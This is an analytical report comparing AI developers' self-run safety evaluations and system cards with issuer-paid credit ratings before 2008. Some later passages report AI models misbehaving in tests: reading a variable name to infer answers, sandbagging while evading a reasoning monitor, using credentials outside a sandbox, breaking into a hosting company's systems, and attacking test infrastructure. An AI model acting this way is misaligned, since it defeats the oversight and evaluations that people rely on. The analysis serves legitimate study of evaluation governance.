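# Developer-run AI evaluations compared with issuer-paid credit ratings

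## How issuer-paid credit ratings worked and how AI models are tested

A credit rating is a letter grade, from AAA down to C or D, that an agency gives a bond after examining how likely the borrower is to repay. An AI evaluation is a test meant to establish what an AI model can do or how much harm it might cause. Few bond investors can inspect the borrower themselves, and few buyers of AI services can inspect the model, so both groups rely on short published judgments. The sellers in both markets also have a large stake in those judgments.

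Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of American mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated the securities, and the ratings turned out to be badly wrong. Whether AI model testing has the same weakness depends on who picks the tester, who pays, and who decides what the public sees.

### What a rating is and who pays for it

Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the credit rating business. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2011) reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that, by some accounts, they issue about 98% of all ratings. Grades from AAA to BBB- count as "investment grade" and anything lower as "junk". Default rates can differ widely between grades. S&P reported that, up to September 2007, 0.04% of the mortgage securities it had first rated AAA had defaulted, compared with 1.09% of those it had first rated BBB.

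Sources disagree about what a credit rating means. The Senate inquiry treats it as a forecast of the probability of default (S&P) or the expected loss (Moody's). Miglionico (2019), in *The disclosure regime of credit rating agencies*, describes it as only a ranking, in which a AAA bond should be safer than an A bond but neither grade implies a particular default rate. The difference affects how to judge whether a rating was wrong, because a ranking can be correct even if every security in it does worse than expected.

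Ratings also have legal force. US rules restrict how much junk debt banks, insurers and pension funds may hold, and sometimes require banks to set aside extra capital against it. The law professor John Coffee (2008) called investment-grade ratings "regulatory licenses" in Senate testimony. Many institutions cannot buy a bond without one, so issuers would keep buying ratings even if everybody knew the agencies inflated them. This is an example of regulatory reliance, in which rules give a rating or an audit official effect and so create demand for it regardless of its accuracy.

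From 1909 until about 1970, rating agencies sold their ratings mainly to investors. Bush (2022), in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, gives two reasons why they stopped. The first was free-riding. Subscribers could photocopy the ratings and pass them on, and other investors could learn something from the prices at which subscribers traded, so the agency bore the whole cost of the research but collected from only a fraction of the people who used it. The second was that agencies working for investors had only public information, and before 1970 their ratings did no better than other measures of credit risk based on the same information. An issuer who wanted a good rating had a reason to share private information with the agency. US securities rules later protected this sharing, and until 2010 a company could show a rating agency confidential information without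 having to publish it.

The issuer-pays model, in which the seller of a security chooses and pays the agency that rates it, began as a solution to a real problem. It also let every investor see the ratings for free and at the same time. Bush calls it one of the industry's key innovations and the root cause of its conflicts of interest, and I think it can be both. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, compared the arrangement to a court in which one of the parties pays the judge's salary.

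For about thirty years, the conflict of interest seemed manageable. Committees decided ratings, so no single analyst could sell one. The agencies charged fees on a fixed schedule and kept analysts' salaries separate from the revenue from their clients. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, concluded that issuers' influence had not led to significant conflicts. In 2008, as Bush recounts, the SEC reported that some agencies had let key participants in the rating process join fee discussions, against the agencies' own policies.

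### How an agency rated a mortgage security

Structured finance means pooling loans and selling claims on the pool in layers of differing risk, called tranches. An investment bank, known as the arranger, gathers a large number of home mortgages and sells securities whose holders receive the borrowers' payments. When borrowers default, the bottom tranche takes the loss first, then the one above it, so the top tranche can be fairly safe even if many of the loans are poor. Its safety depends on the size of the tranches below it. If a rating agency's model projects that 30% of the pool's income has to go towards absorbing losses, the tranches that draw on the other 70% can get a AAA rating.

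An arranger can therefore redesign a mortgage deal until it gets the desired rating, whereas an analyst rating a company has to take the company more or less as it is.

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* describes the usual sequence. The arranger sent the agency a "loan tape", typically a spreadsheet listing each mortgage's amount, the house's location, the borrower's credit score and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. The arranger also sent a plan of the tranches, showing which ones it meant to be investment grade. An analyst entered the tape into the agency's statistical model, which estimated losses from the record of past mortgages, and then compared the cushion against losses in the plan with the one the model indicated was needed. The analyst also checked the cash flows and the legal documents, but the agency scrutinized the loans themselves much less. Miglionico points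 out that the agencies' models used confidential information from the issuer rather than the agencies' own due diligence.

Analysts and bankers then often negotiated over how a particular feature of the deal would affect a particular tranche's rating. Levin described bankers who substituted worse assets at the last minute, pressed analysts to waive their procedures and sometimes tried to have a difficult analyst taken off the deal. After the negotiations, the analyst took a recommendation to the rating committee, the committee voted, and the agency told the arranger the result. An arranger who disliked the result could appeal. The agency made the ratings public once the arranger had indicated that the issuer accepted them. The process usually took several weeks. Moody's and S&P each rated about 10,000 mortgage securities over 2006 and 2007, and the group at Moody's that did this work had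 about 25 analysts.

An arranger could show the same pool to two or three agencies, hear what ratings to expect from each, adjust the deal, and hire the agency whose answer it liked best. An agency usually earned its fee only if the arranger used its rating, although some contracts provided a smaller payment for work on a rating that was never published. Jerome Fons, formerly of Moody's, said that sellers of structured securities "typically chose the agency with the lowest standards", as Risk.net reported in *Rating agencies "sold their souls"*.

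Rating shopping is getting several provisional ratings and publishing only the most favourable. An agency can respond with rating catering, which means loosening its standards to win or keep an issuer's business. Unlike catering, shopping can mislead investors even if every agency is honest, because honest agencies disagree and investors see only the most favourable rating.

Senate investigators found emails that appear to show rating agencies catering to their clients. An S&P analyst complained that a new version of the ratings model could have been released months earlier if the firm had not needed to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". (Subprime loans went to borrowers with weak credit; Alt-A loans required little or no documentation.) In another exchange, a Merrill Lynch banker accepted a revised fee from Moody's on the understanding that Moody's would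 work with the bank towards "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Levin added that, in a longer version of the exchange, Moody's told the bank that its analysis was independent of any discussion of fees. The exchange therefore shows that a client tried to tie the fee to the rating, but it does not establish whether Moody's went along.

Arrangers then repeated the process by pooling tranches from many mortgage deals, often tranches rated BBB, and cutting the pool into new tranches, some of which received AAA ratings. The product was called a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. The agencies used each pooled tranche's existing rating as an input to their CDO models and did not re-examine the mortgages, so an error in the first rating carried over into the second.

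### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

American house prices peaked in 2006. By January 2007 nearly 10% of subprime loans were delinquent, yet S&P issued over 1,500 new ratings of mortgage securities in the first week of July. On 10 July Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities. S&P put 612 on watch the same day and downgraded 498 of them two days later. Thousands more downgrades followed over the next several months. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reproduces BlackRock Solutions figures showing that, by February 2010, 93% of the subprime securities issued with a AAA rating in 2006 had fallen to junk, along with 91% of those issued in 2007.

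According to remarks at a hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official panel that investigated the crisis, Moody's gave its AAA rating to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* quotes the remarks. The 83% includes any downgrade, however small, on mortgage securities of every kind, while the 93% covers only downgrades to junk among subprime deals.

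The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies", but that does not settle how far the conflict of interest was to blame. The Commission listed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings as one cause of the failures at Moody's, along with faulty computer models, the drive for market share, too few staff and a lack of public oversight.

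The agencies blamed the economy for the downgrades. Moody's chief executive told the Senate, in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel* (2010), that the 2006 loans had at first performed as expected, and that the AAA securities would have held up had conditions not worsened in a way nobody had anticipated. One would expect him to argue this, and the internal emails make it hard to accept as the whole story, but the pattern of the downgrades doesn't refute it. Of the AAA subprime securities issued in 2004, only 11% had fallen to junk by February 2010, compared with 53% of those issued in 2005 and 93% of those issued in 2006. Standards that slipped further each year would produce this pattern, but so would constant standards followed by a fall in house prices, since people who bought near the peak had the least room to sell or refinance. Of the 2006 AAA securities backed by fixed-rate loans to prime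 borrowers, 81% had also become junk.

A downgrade is also different from a loss. It records a change in the agency's opinion, and the security may still pay in full. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (2018) summarises research on how mortgage securities without a government-agency guarantee performed between 2007 and 2013. AAA subprime securities did better than other parts of the market, and cumulative losses on AAA securities of all kinds averaged only 2.3%. These results seriously challenge the popular account, but they would not have helped investors whose rules obliged them to sell in 2007, when there were hardly any buyers. AAA ratings also still look poor against the 0.04% default rate that S&P had advertised. I think the downgrade figures are good evidence that the ratings failed the people who relied on them at the time, but weak evidence about why.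 Economists have since tried to isolate the effect of payment and competition statistically.

### Five features of the agencies' position

Suppose the conflict did matter. It was then made up of several separate things, and one can ask about each of them for any other kind of tester:

1. Who chooses the rater?
2. Who pays?
3. Who controls publication?
4. Who relies on the result?
5. How soon do errors show?

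The arranger of a mortgage security chose which agency would rate it. Bush treats this choice as the issuers' main source of influence, because they could press an agency for a higher rating by threatening to take the next deal to a competitor. The issuer's side also paid the agencies well. The combined revenues of the three big agencies rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, and most of the increase came from rating complex products. The side that pays usually also chooses the agency, but the two roles can be separated. After the crisis, Congress told the SEC to set up a system that would assign agencies to structured deals, so that issuers would still pay for the initial rating but not choose who gave it. The SEC never put such a system into operation.

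The agency wrote the rating but published it only after the issuer accepted it. If the arranger turned down a provisional rating, that rating stayed private. An investor looking at one AAA rating therefore could not tell whether a second agency had rated the same pool lower.

Ratings were relied on by investors, who had no contract with the agency, and by regulators, who had written them into their rules. According to a federal handbook for bank supervisors, investors generally accepted ratings instead of investigating the underlying assets. Yet S&P's standard disclaimer warned users not to rely on its ratings when making any investment decision, and the agencies persuaded courts to dismiss investors' lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. An agency whose ratings were wrong could therefore cause losses for many people without owing them anything.

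Rating errors were slow to show while house prices were rising, because borrowers in difficulty could refinance, so bad loans and good loans looked much the same for a year or two. The agencies also had some control over when bad news came out. In July 2006 S&P revised its mortgage model to require 40% more protection for BBB subprime securities. It applied the new model to new deals but did not retest old ones, and Moody's did the same with its own revised model. Levin thought retesting would probably have led to downgrades and angered issuers. He also quoted "IBG-YBG" ("I'll be gone, you'll be gone"), a shorthand bankers used at the time.

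The delay matters because the standard defence of a conflicted rater is that an agency that sells bad ratings will lose the reputation that makes its ratings worth buying. This argument is reasonable when mistakes surface quickly, but it gets weaker the longer they take. Bush adds that it is weakest in a boom, when investors are most trusting and an agency has least to fear from being lax.

### Who tests AI models

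The AI systems in this report are large models that can write text and computer code. They can also carry out long tasks on their own when a user connects them to software tools. Three kinds of organisation test them.

The first is the developer, the company that builds and sells the model. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test a model before release and publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model (older and shorter ones are called model cards). A system card usually contains capability claims, which state what the model can do, most often as scores on standard tests called benchmarks. It may also contain safety claims, which state that the model's risk is low or that its safeguards are good enough. A developer-run evaluation is any test that the developer itself designs or chooses, runs and reports, as if a bond issuer graded its own bonds.

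Independent evaluators are separate from both the developer and the government. METR, an American non-profit, is one of the best known. These evaluators test models or review developers' safety claims. For much of this work, they need the developer to give them access to unreleased models, records of a model's reasoning, training data, internal documents or staff. Rating agencies once had a similar need, which they met through the issuer-pays model.

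The main government institutes that test AI models are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A government can fund its own testers so that they don't need fees from developers, but it may have political reasons to prefer a particular result.

Buyers of AI work and buyers of structured finance products both have trouble checking what they buy. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a job that would take a skilled employee several days, such as rewriting a large piece of software. The company can look over the finished product at little expense, but checking every line and decision can cost a large share of what it hoped to save. An investor with a claim on a pool of mortgages was in much the same position. Reading the loan files was possible in principle but hardly worth the money for any one buyer. Buyers in such markets rely on someone else's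 assurance, so the quality of what they buy comes to depend on the quality of that assurance.

One objection is that the likeness stops there, because a buyer of long, autonomous AI work faces no conflicted third-party rater. Mortgage investors trusted a third party that looked neutral but was paid by the seller. On this view, the AI buyer hears claims directly from the developer, knows it has something to sell, and can discount those claims accordingly or try the model on a few jobs before committing. The objection has some merit, since investors could not try out a mortgage security and an open interest is easier to allow for than a hidden one.

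The objection that AI models have no outside rater would be wrong if outside evaluators do rate them and depend on developers much as rating agencies depended on arrangers. Even if the objection is factually right, the comparison with credit ratings could still hold if buyers treat a developer's own tests much as investors treated a AAA rating. The seller would then be grading its own product. Whether an outside rater exists also determines which remedies could work, because reforms such as assigning raters at random, or making issuers change agencies every few years, require one. Without an outside rater, buyers of AI work need a different remedy.

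## Whether developers' own evaluations amount to issuer-paid ratings

The disagreement over developer-run evaluations is largely about whether a system card is more like a prospectus or a credit rating. A buyer of mortgage securities in 2006 could consult both a prospectus, in which the seller described the deal, and a grade from a rating agency. If a system card is a kind of prospectus, readers know whose interests it serves, and the comparison with credit ratings mostly fails. If it does the job of a rating, developers are grading their own products, which arrangers of mortgage securities could not do before 2008.

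### The case that a system card is only a prospectus

A developer puts its name on its system card, as a seller of securities does on a prospectus. Readers know that neither document is a neutral opinion, so they can allow for the author's wish to sell.

Readers can also learn which of a developer's claims to discount. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Lawrence Chan answered "Of course not", but found that developers' specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct, while the comparisons they draw from those scores mislead. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it advertised a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, and it compared the result with scores that other models had achieved without such prompting. Under the same conditions as the other models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.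 The caption mentioned the prompting, so a suspicious reader could have known to check the comparison.

Buyers can also ignore the scores and try the model themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all users and costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A company can give the model a sample of tasks its staff have already done and compare the results with theirs. Chan suggests keeping a fixed set of problems that current models cannot solve and testing each new release on them.

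AI buyers also face no cutoff like the one between BBB- and junk. No rule stops a company from buying a model with a low score, so nobody can sell a good score as a regulatory license. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists results on fourteen benchmarks. On one of them, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.2 scores 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9%, and a buyer who cares mainly about workflows can act on that.

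It is also unclear whether the AI industry has a rater that could have a conflict of interest. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "auditing" for rigorous outside checks that draw on deep access to non-public information. They report that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. They define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest, where an auditor depends heavily on what the company supplies. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. On this evidence, the AI industry lacks a proper rater and needs to create one before deciding who should pay it.

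The prospectus comparison works well for capability claims but much less well for safety claims. A company can learn from a short trial whether Fable 5.2 can rewrite its billing software, but not whether a team of biologists could use the underlying model to develop a new weapon, because testing this requires expert volunteers and a version of the model without its safeguards. Most of the people such a weapon would harm are not customers, so they cannot protect themselves by buying something else.

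Outsiders can inspect developers' system cards. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared several developers' cards in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The analysis aimed to assess how transparent and verifiable the reporting was and did not evaluate the models, so a card could do well in such a review and still reach the wrong conclusion about the model.

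US securities law also lets investors sue over material misstatements in a prospectus, which gives readers a reason to trust it beyond the seller's reputation. A customer who relied on a mistaken system card would have a much less certain legal claim. Brundage and colleagues establish that outside scrutiny is shallow rather than absent, and shallow scrutiny can still reassure people.

### How a developer grades its own model

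Many system cards both describe and grade a model, whereas a prospectus only describes a security. OpenAI assigns its models levels such as High and Critical under its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2 for models that could help with chemical and biological weapons. These levels affect which safeguards a developer puts in place before release. Like credit ratings, they condense many confidential test results into a short judgment that other people rely on, and the developer makes every decision in that process.

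A developer that evaluates its own model starts by choosing the tests. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company dropped its older cybersecurity tests, on which models had come close to the maximum score, and adopted four public benchmarks and two internal ones. It also retired two of its three tests for Critical biological capability and added three new ones. OpenAI had good reasons for these changes, though it needed nobody's consent to make them. In one retired test, the model had to pick out proteins that bind to a target without being told how many there were, and some interim versions of Astra worked out the number from a variable whose name contained "single_true". OpenAI published the old results one last time, and Astra fell far below the company's threshold on both retired tests, so OpenAI did not need the new tests to reach a favourable verdict.

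The developer next decides how much effort to put into drawing out a model's full ability, which researchers call *elicitation*. This includes better prompts, more computing time, more attempts and extra training. A developer that wants a low score can stop early without falsifying anything. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra tried to break into a web browser with the help of up to 64 subordinate agents, and it first succeeded after 29 hours. A tester who had allowed it only a day would have recorded a failure. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

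Test settings can also determine the result. OpenAI has a 60-question test of the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon, with a threshold of 80% based on experts' answers. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions. Counting each refusal as correct, as OpenAI does, raised the score to 90%. Without that adjustment, Astra would have passed two of the four tests for the High level instead of three. OpenAI's practice made the model look more dangerous. It is probably the right way to estimate underlying ability, though scoring the model as the public receives it is also defensible.

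Comparisons between companies are even less exact. Anthropic lists Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% on a cybersecurity benchmark and an OpenAI model at 61%, but notes in a footnote that each laboratory's score comes from different tasks.

The developer compares the results with thresholds it wrote itself. In one of OpenAI's new biology tests, the model must predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40. The company admits that the threshold was difficult to set and calls it "indicative", which leaves room for judgment when a model passes it. Developers also revise the broader definitions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

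Developers have considerable power over their own evaluations if they can revise the thresholds, even if a revision doesn't necessarily loosen them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects that a developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will move the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. He also expects developers to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold when it technically had not. Both would be sensible responses to a badly drawn threshold, but they would prevent outsiders from predicting the grade from the published rule.

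At OpenAI, sign-off begins with a confidential staff report on safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release. This resembles a rating committee's vote, but OpenAI's leaders run the company whose model they are approving, while a rating committee did not run the bank selling the bonds.

Finally, the developer publishes the card, usually when it releases the model, and leaves out details that might help an attacker. The developer can also amend the card later. OpenAI logged six updates to Astra's card in the four weeks after the model's release. One corrected scores on a health benchmark that the company had run with the wrong configuration. Another expanded a caveat to explain that the absence of observed failures in the alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other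 settings. OpenAI deserves credit for listing these changes openly, but people who read the card on the first day saw a somewhat more confident version. The card also includes results from outside testers.

### Whether reputation restrains a self-rater

A rating agency had at least some commercial reason to refuse a client, because inflating one bank's grade could hurt the agency's reputation and make its ratings worth less to every other bank. Self-rating by AI developers is worse than the issuer-pays model in this respect. A developer's testing staff may be scrupulous, but the developer gains from the launch and has no separate ratings business to protect.

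Developers could reply that they have reputations of their own, and stronger reasons to protect them than mortgage bankers had. They sell to the same customers repeatedly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a buyer who felt cheated by one set of claims could soon punish the company by ignoring the next. Developers also keep running their models after the sale, whereas arrangers passed the mortgages on. Some failures harm developers directly. In 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that the company then paused some of its training for two weeks to tighten its controls.

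As with the agencies, though, reputation is a weaker restraint when errors take a long time to show, and a claim that some catastrophe is unlikely could be wrong for years without anyone finding out. Developers also depend less on being believed. A rating agency sells little besides its credibility, whereas a developer could keep selling a very good model to people who no longer believed its risk assessments.

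### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its most severe cybersecurity grade, whereas a developer behaving like an issuer shopping for a AAA rating would be expected to give its own model a reassuring one.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level of its framework. It had classified earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It confirmed the finding on 1 September and released Astra two days later. A model qualifies as Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

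The most striking evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated because Astra could have learned about old flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded by using a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore assembled a second set of 20 flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

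OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on real software, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra successfully attacked a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

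Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results alone would hardly have required a Critical rating. OpenAI relied on its own experiments, which covered two hardened targets, although its definition refers to "many". That left doubt about whether the definition was met, and OpenAI chose the higher risk level, as a cautious safety team should.

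Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, limited access to its advanced cybersecurity functions, and warned customers that the new monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. An arranger who received such an unwelcome credit rating would have appealed it or tried another agency.

But besides assigning the Critical rating, OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and it concluded that they did. As evidence, the company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of adversarial cybersecurity tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their assigned task, Sol attacked it in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

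OpenAI also published unfavorable evidence. It found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, and the UK AI Security Institute found that the model had abilities that could help it do so. Publishing these findings suggests that OpenAI was not trying to hide bad news. But OpenAI's own leaders decided that the good evidence outweighed the bad, and the launch depended on that decision.

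### Anthropic's judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2 and biology

Anthropic's self-rating of Claude Mythos 5.2 two months later went in the opposite direction. Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a CB-2 model as one that could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic has treated its recent Mythos models as CB-1 but not CB-2, though with little confidence. In June it called the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It then updated the relevant threshold, and in September it held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

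In November Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence from the system card. Anthropic gave participants up to 16 hours with the model to work on one of two demanding scientific scenarios, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders then assessed their reports.

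Graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work done with it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

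The low feasibility scores are a fair reason to think that the model cannot yet substitute for a rare expert. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. The lack of a stated threshold is a serious gap. The estimated time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, yet the grade stayed the same. That may have been right, but a reader cannot tell whether a feasibility score of 5, or a saving of 30 days, would have changed the grade. OpenAI's thresholds for its biology tests may be rough, but at least an outsider can see how far below them a model falls.

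Meanwhile, Anthropic was selling Mythos 5.2 to vetted scientists as its most capable model for biology research. It advertised a score of 85.1% in designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, up from 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. The two results are compatible, since a model can design proteins well and still plan a large project badly. But Anthropic chose both tests, and it gains from a high score in protein design and a low score in project planning.

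Another threshold in the same release was more disputed. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for models that double the pace of its own AI research, and the company judged in the card that Mythos 5.2 did not meet it. Mowshowitz objects that the point estimate was 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 re-estimates came out at two or more. These figures do not rule out that the model met the threshold. The day after the launch, Anthropic updated its S-1, the SEC filing a company makes before first selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

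The S-1 contains a prospectus, so Anthropic was by then describing its progress there as well as in the system card. The two statements are compatible on a close reading, but someone who read only the system card would have been more reassured than a prospective shareholder reading the S-1 a day later.

### Which way the incentive points

An issuer of mortgage securities always wanted a higher grade, so investors who understood the conflict knew which way to correct for it. A developer wants high scores for coding or office work but low ones for misbehaviour. Anthropic reported, for example, that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Readers can still guess the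 direction of any bias in claims like these.

Dangerous capabilities are a harder case because the same skill can be both a selling point and a hazard. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws. Criminals would pay for that ability, as would companies trying to secure their systems.

An alarming evaluation result can also advertise the model. *The AI Eval Political Economy* (Leicht) argues that findings about frightening capabilities attract media attention and also help developers, because a warning that a model could assist a cyberattack implies that it is very good at cybersecurity. Developers can encourage such findings through the access they give testers and the results they feature in their system cards. Suspicion of such hype is widespread enough that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered the public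 evidence on an earlier Anthropic model in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho).

OpenAI's announcements of Astra fit Leicht's argument fairly well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) opens by calling Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and announces the Critical rating in the next sentence. The perfect score on ExploitBench appeared in a post about safety. But publicity doesn't explain the whole episode well, because a company that only wanted attention could have issued the warning without the delays, the access limits and the added monitoring. Those measures also make Astra an exception to Leicht's wider complaint, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, that developers released models with worrying test results and changed nothing.

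Developers can also benefit from reassuring results. After releasing GPT-4, OpenAI tested whether it helped people with five parts of making a biological weapon, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan objects that the company treated the parts as five unrelated experiments and so made its threshold for significance five times stricter. According to Chan, combining the parts as stages of a single task gives a significant effect for people who already had expertise. The strict correction made the model look safer, though such corrections can be defended in general.

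Readers therefore cannot follow the prospectus argument and mark down every self-rating by a fixed amount. It is more useful to compare what each judgment allowed the developer to do. OpenAI graded Astra as more dangerous and then found its safeguards sufficient, while Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next danger level. Both companies released their models. If self-interest distorts these evaluations, the distortion is most likely to appear in the final judgment that a release is acceptable, and individual scores could err in either direction. These two releases cannot show such a distortion, because both companies would also have released their models if they had judged the risks correctly. OpenAI, at least, also held its model back for a time.

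### The two arrangements compared

The table sets developer-run evaluations against issuer-paid ratings on the five features of the agencies' position.

| Feature | Issuer-paid rating | Developer-run evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the rater? | The arranger, mainly from three large agencies | The developer rates itself and also chooses the tests |
| Who pays? | The issuer's side, often only if it uses the rating | The developer, whatever the result |
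| Who controls publication? | The agency publishes once the issuer accepts the rating | The developer decides what to publish and can amend it later |
| Who relies on the result? | Investors, and regulators whose rules refer to ratings | Customers, officials and the public, but no general rule ties purchases to a score |
| How soon do errors show? | Often after a year or more, when house prices stop rising | Quickly for many capability claims, and perhaps only after an accident for safety claims |

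Developers' own evaluations most resemble issuer-paid ratings in choice and publication, where a developer has more control than any arranger had. An arranger could reject an agency's rating, but it could not write the agency's scale or sit on its committee. The payment arrangements are only partly similar. A developer funds the tests even when it dislikes the results, so its testers' fee does not depend on a good grade, but revenue from a launch can put similar pressure on the people who make the final decision.

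The comparison is weaker on reliance, since a system card openly comes from a developer with a stake in the model, and no rule requires customers to base their purchases on its results. The comparison also fails for claims that a customer can check in an afternoon. The argument that developers' evaluations resemble a prospectus is right about most claims of what a model can do. But when a developer claims that its model is safe enough to release, it acts as the rater, with fewer outside restraints than Moody's or S&P had.

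Unlike mortgages, AI models can also behave differently while they are being rated. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately failed, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that attempted this. Compared with other recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict, as Help Net Security reported. An honest developer could therefore publish a grade that is too reassuring, and changing who pays for the test would not correct it.

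## The case that independent evaluators remove the conflict of interest

Independent evaluators are the obvious remedy if the problem with a safety claim is that the developer grades itself. Anyone who proposes them has to explain why they would do better than Moody's and S&P, which were also third parties when they rated securities for mortgage investors.

Explanations of how independence removes the conflict of interest depend largely on where the evaluator's money comes from. Some evaluators accept developers' money and rely on rules to keep it from affecting their findings, while METR refuses it. Other people want to make evaluation a regulated profession, like financial auditing.

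### Evaluators that developers pay

Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI picked four organisations in November 2026 to examine its internal models. One of them was Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety risks. Apollo thinks developers should pay for this work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluation should become an established industry and that evaluators therefore need fair pay. It generally asks its clients for fair market value, at least until the field is mature enough for other arrangements.

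Apollo has published four rules about the money:

- It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome.
- It takes no other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluation.
- It turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

Without the second rule, a developer could pay a flat fee for the evaluation and then reward a favorable result with a research grant. Apollo also promises to act against a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality. Rating catering becomes such a race when several agencies do it at once.

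OpenAI's side of the bargain looks much the same. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, either as money or as free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some assessors decline. (OpenAI also reserves the right to approve what they publish.)

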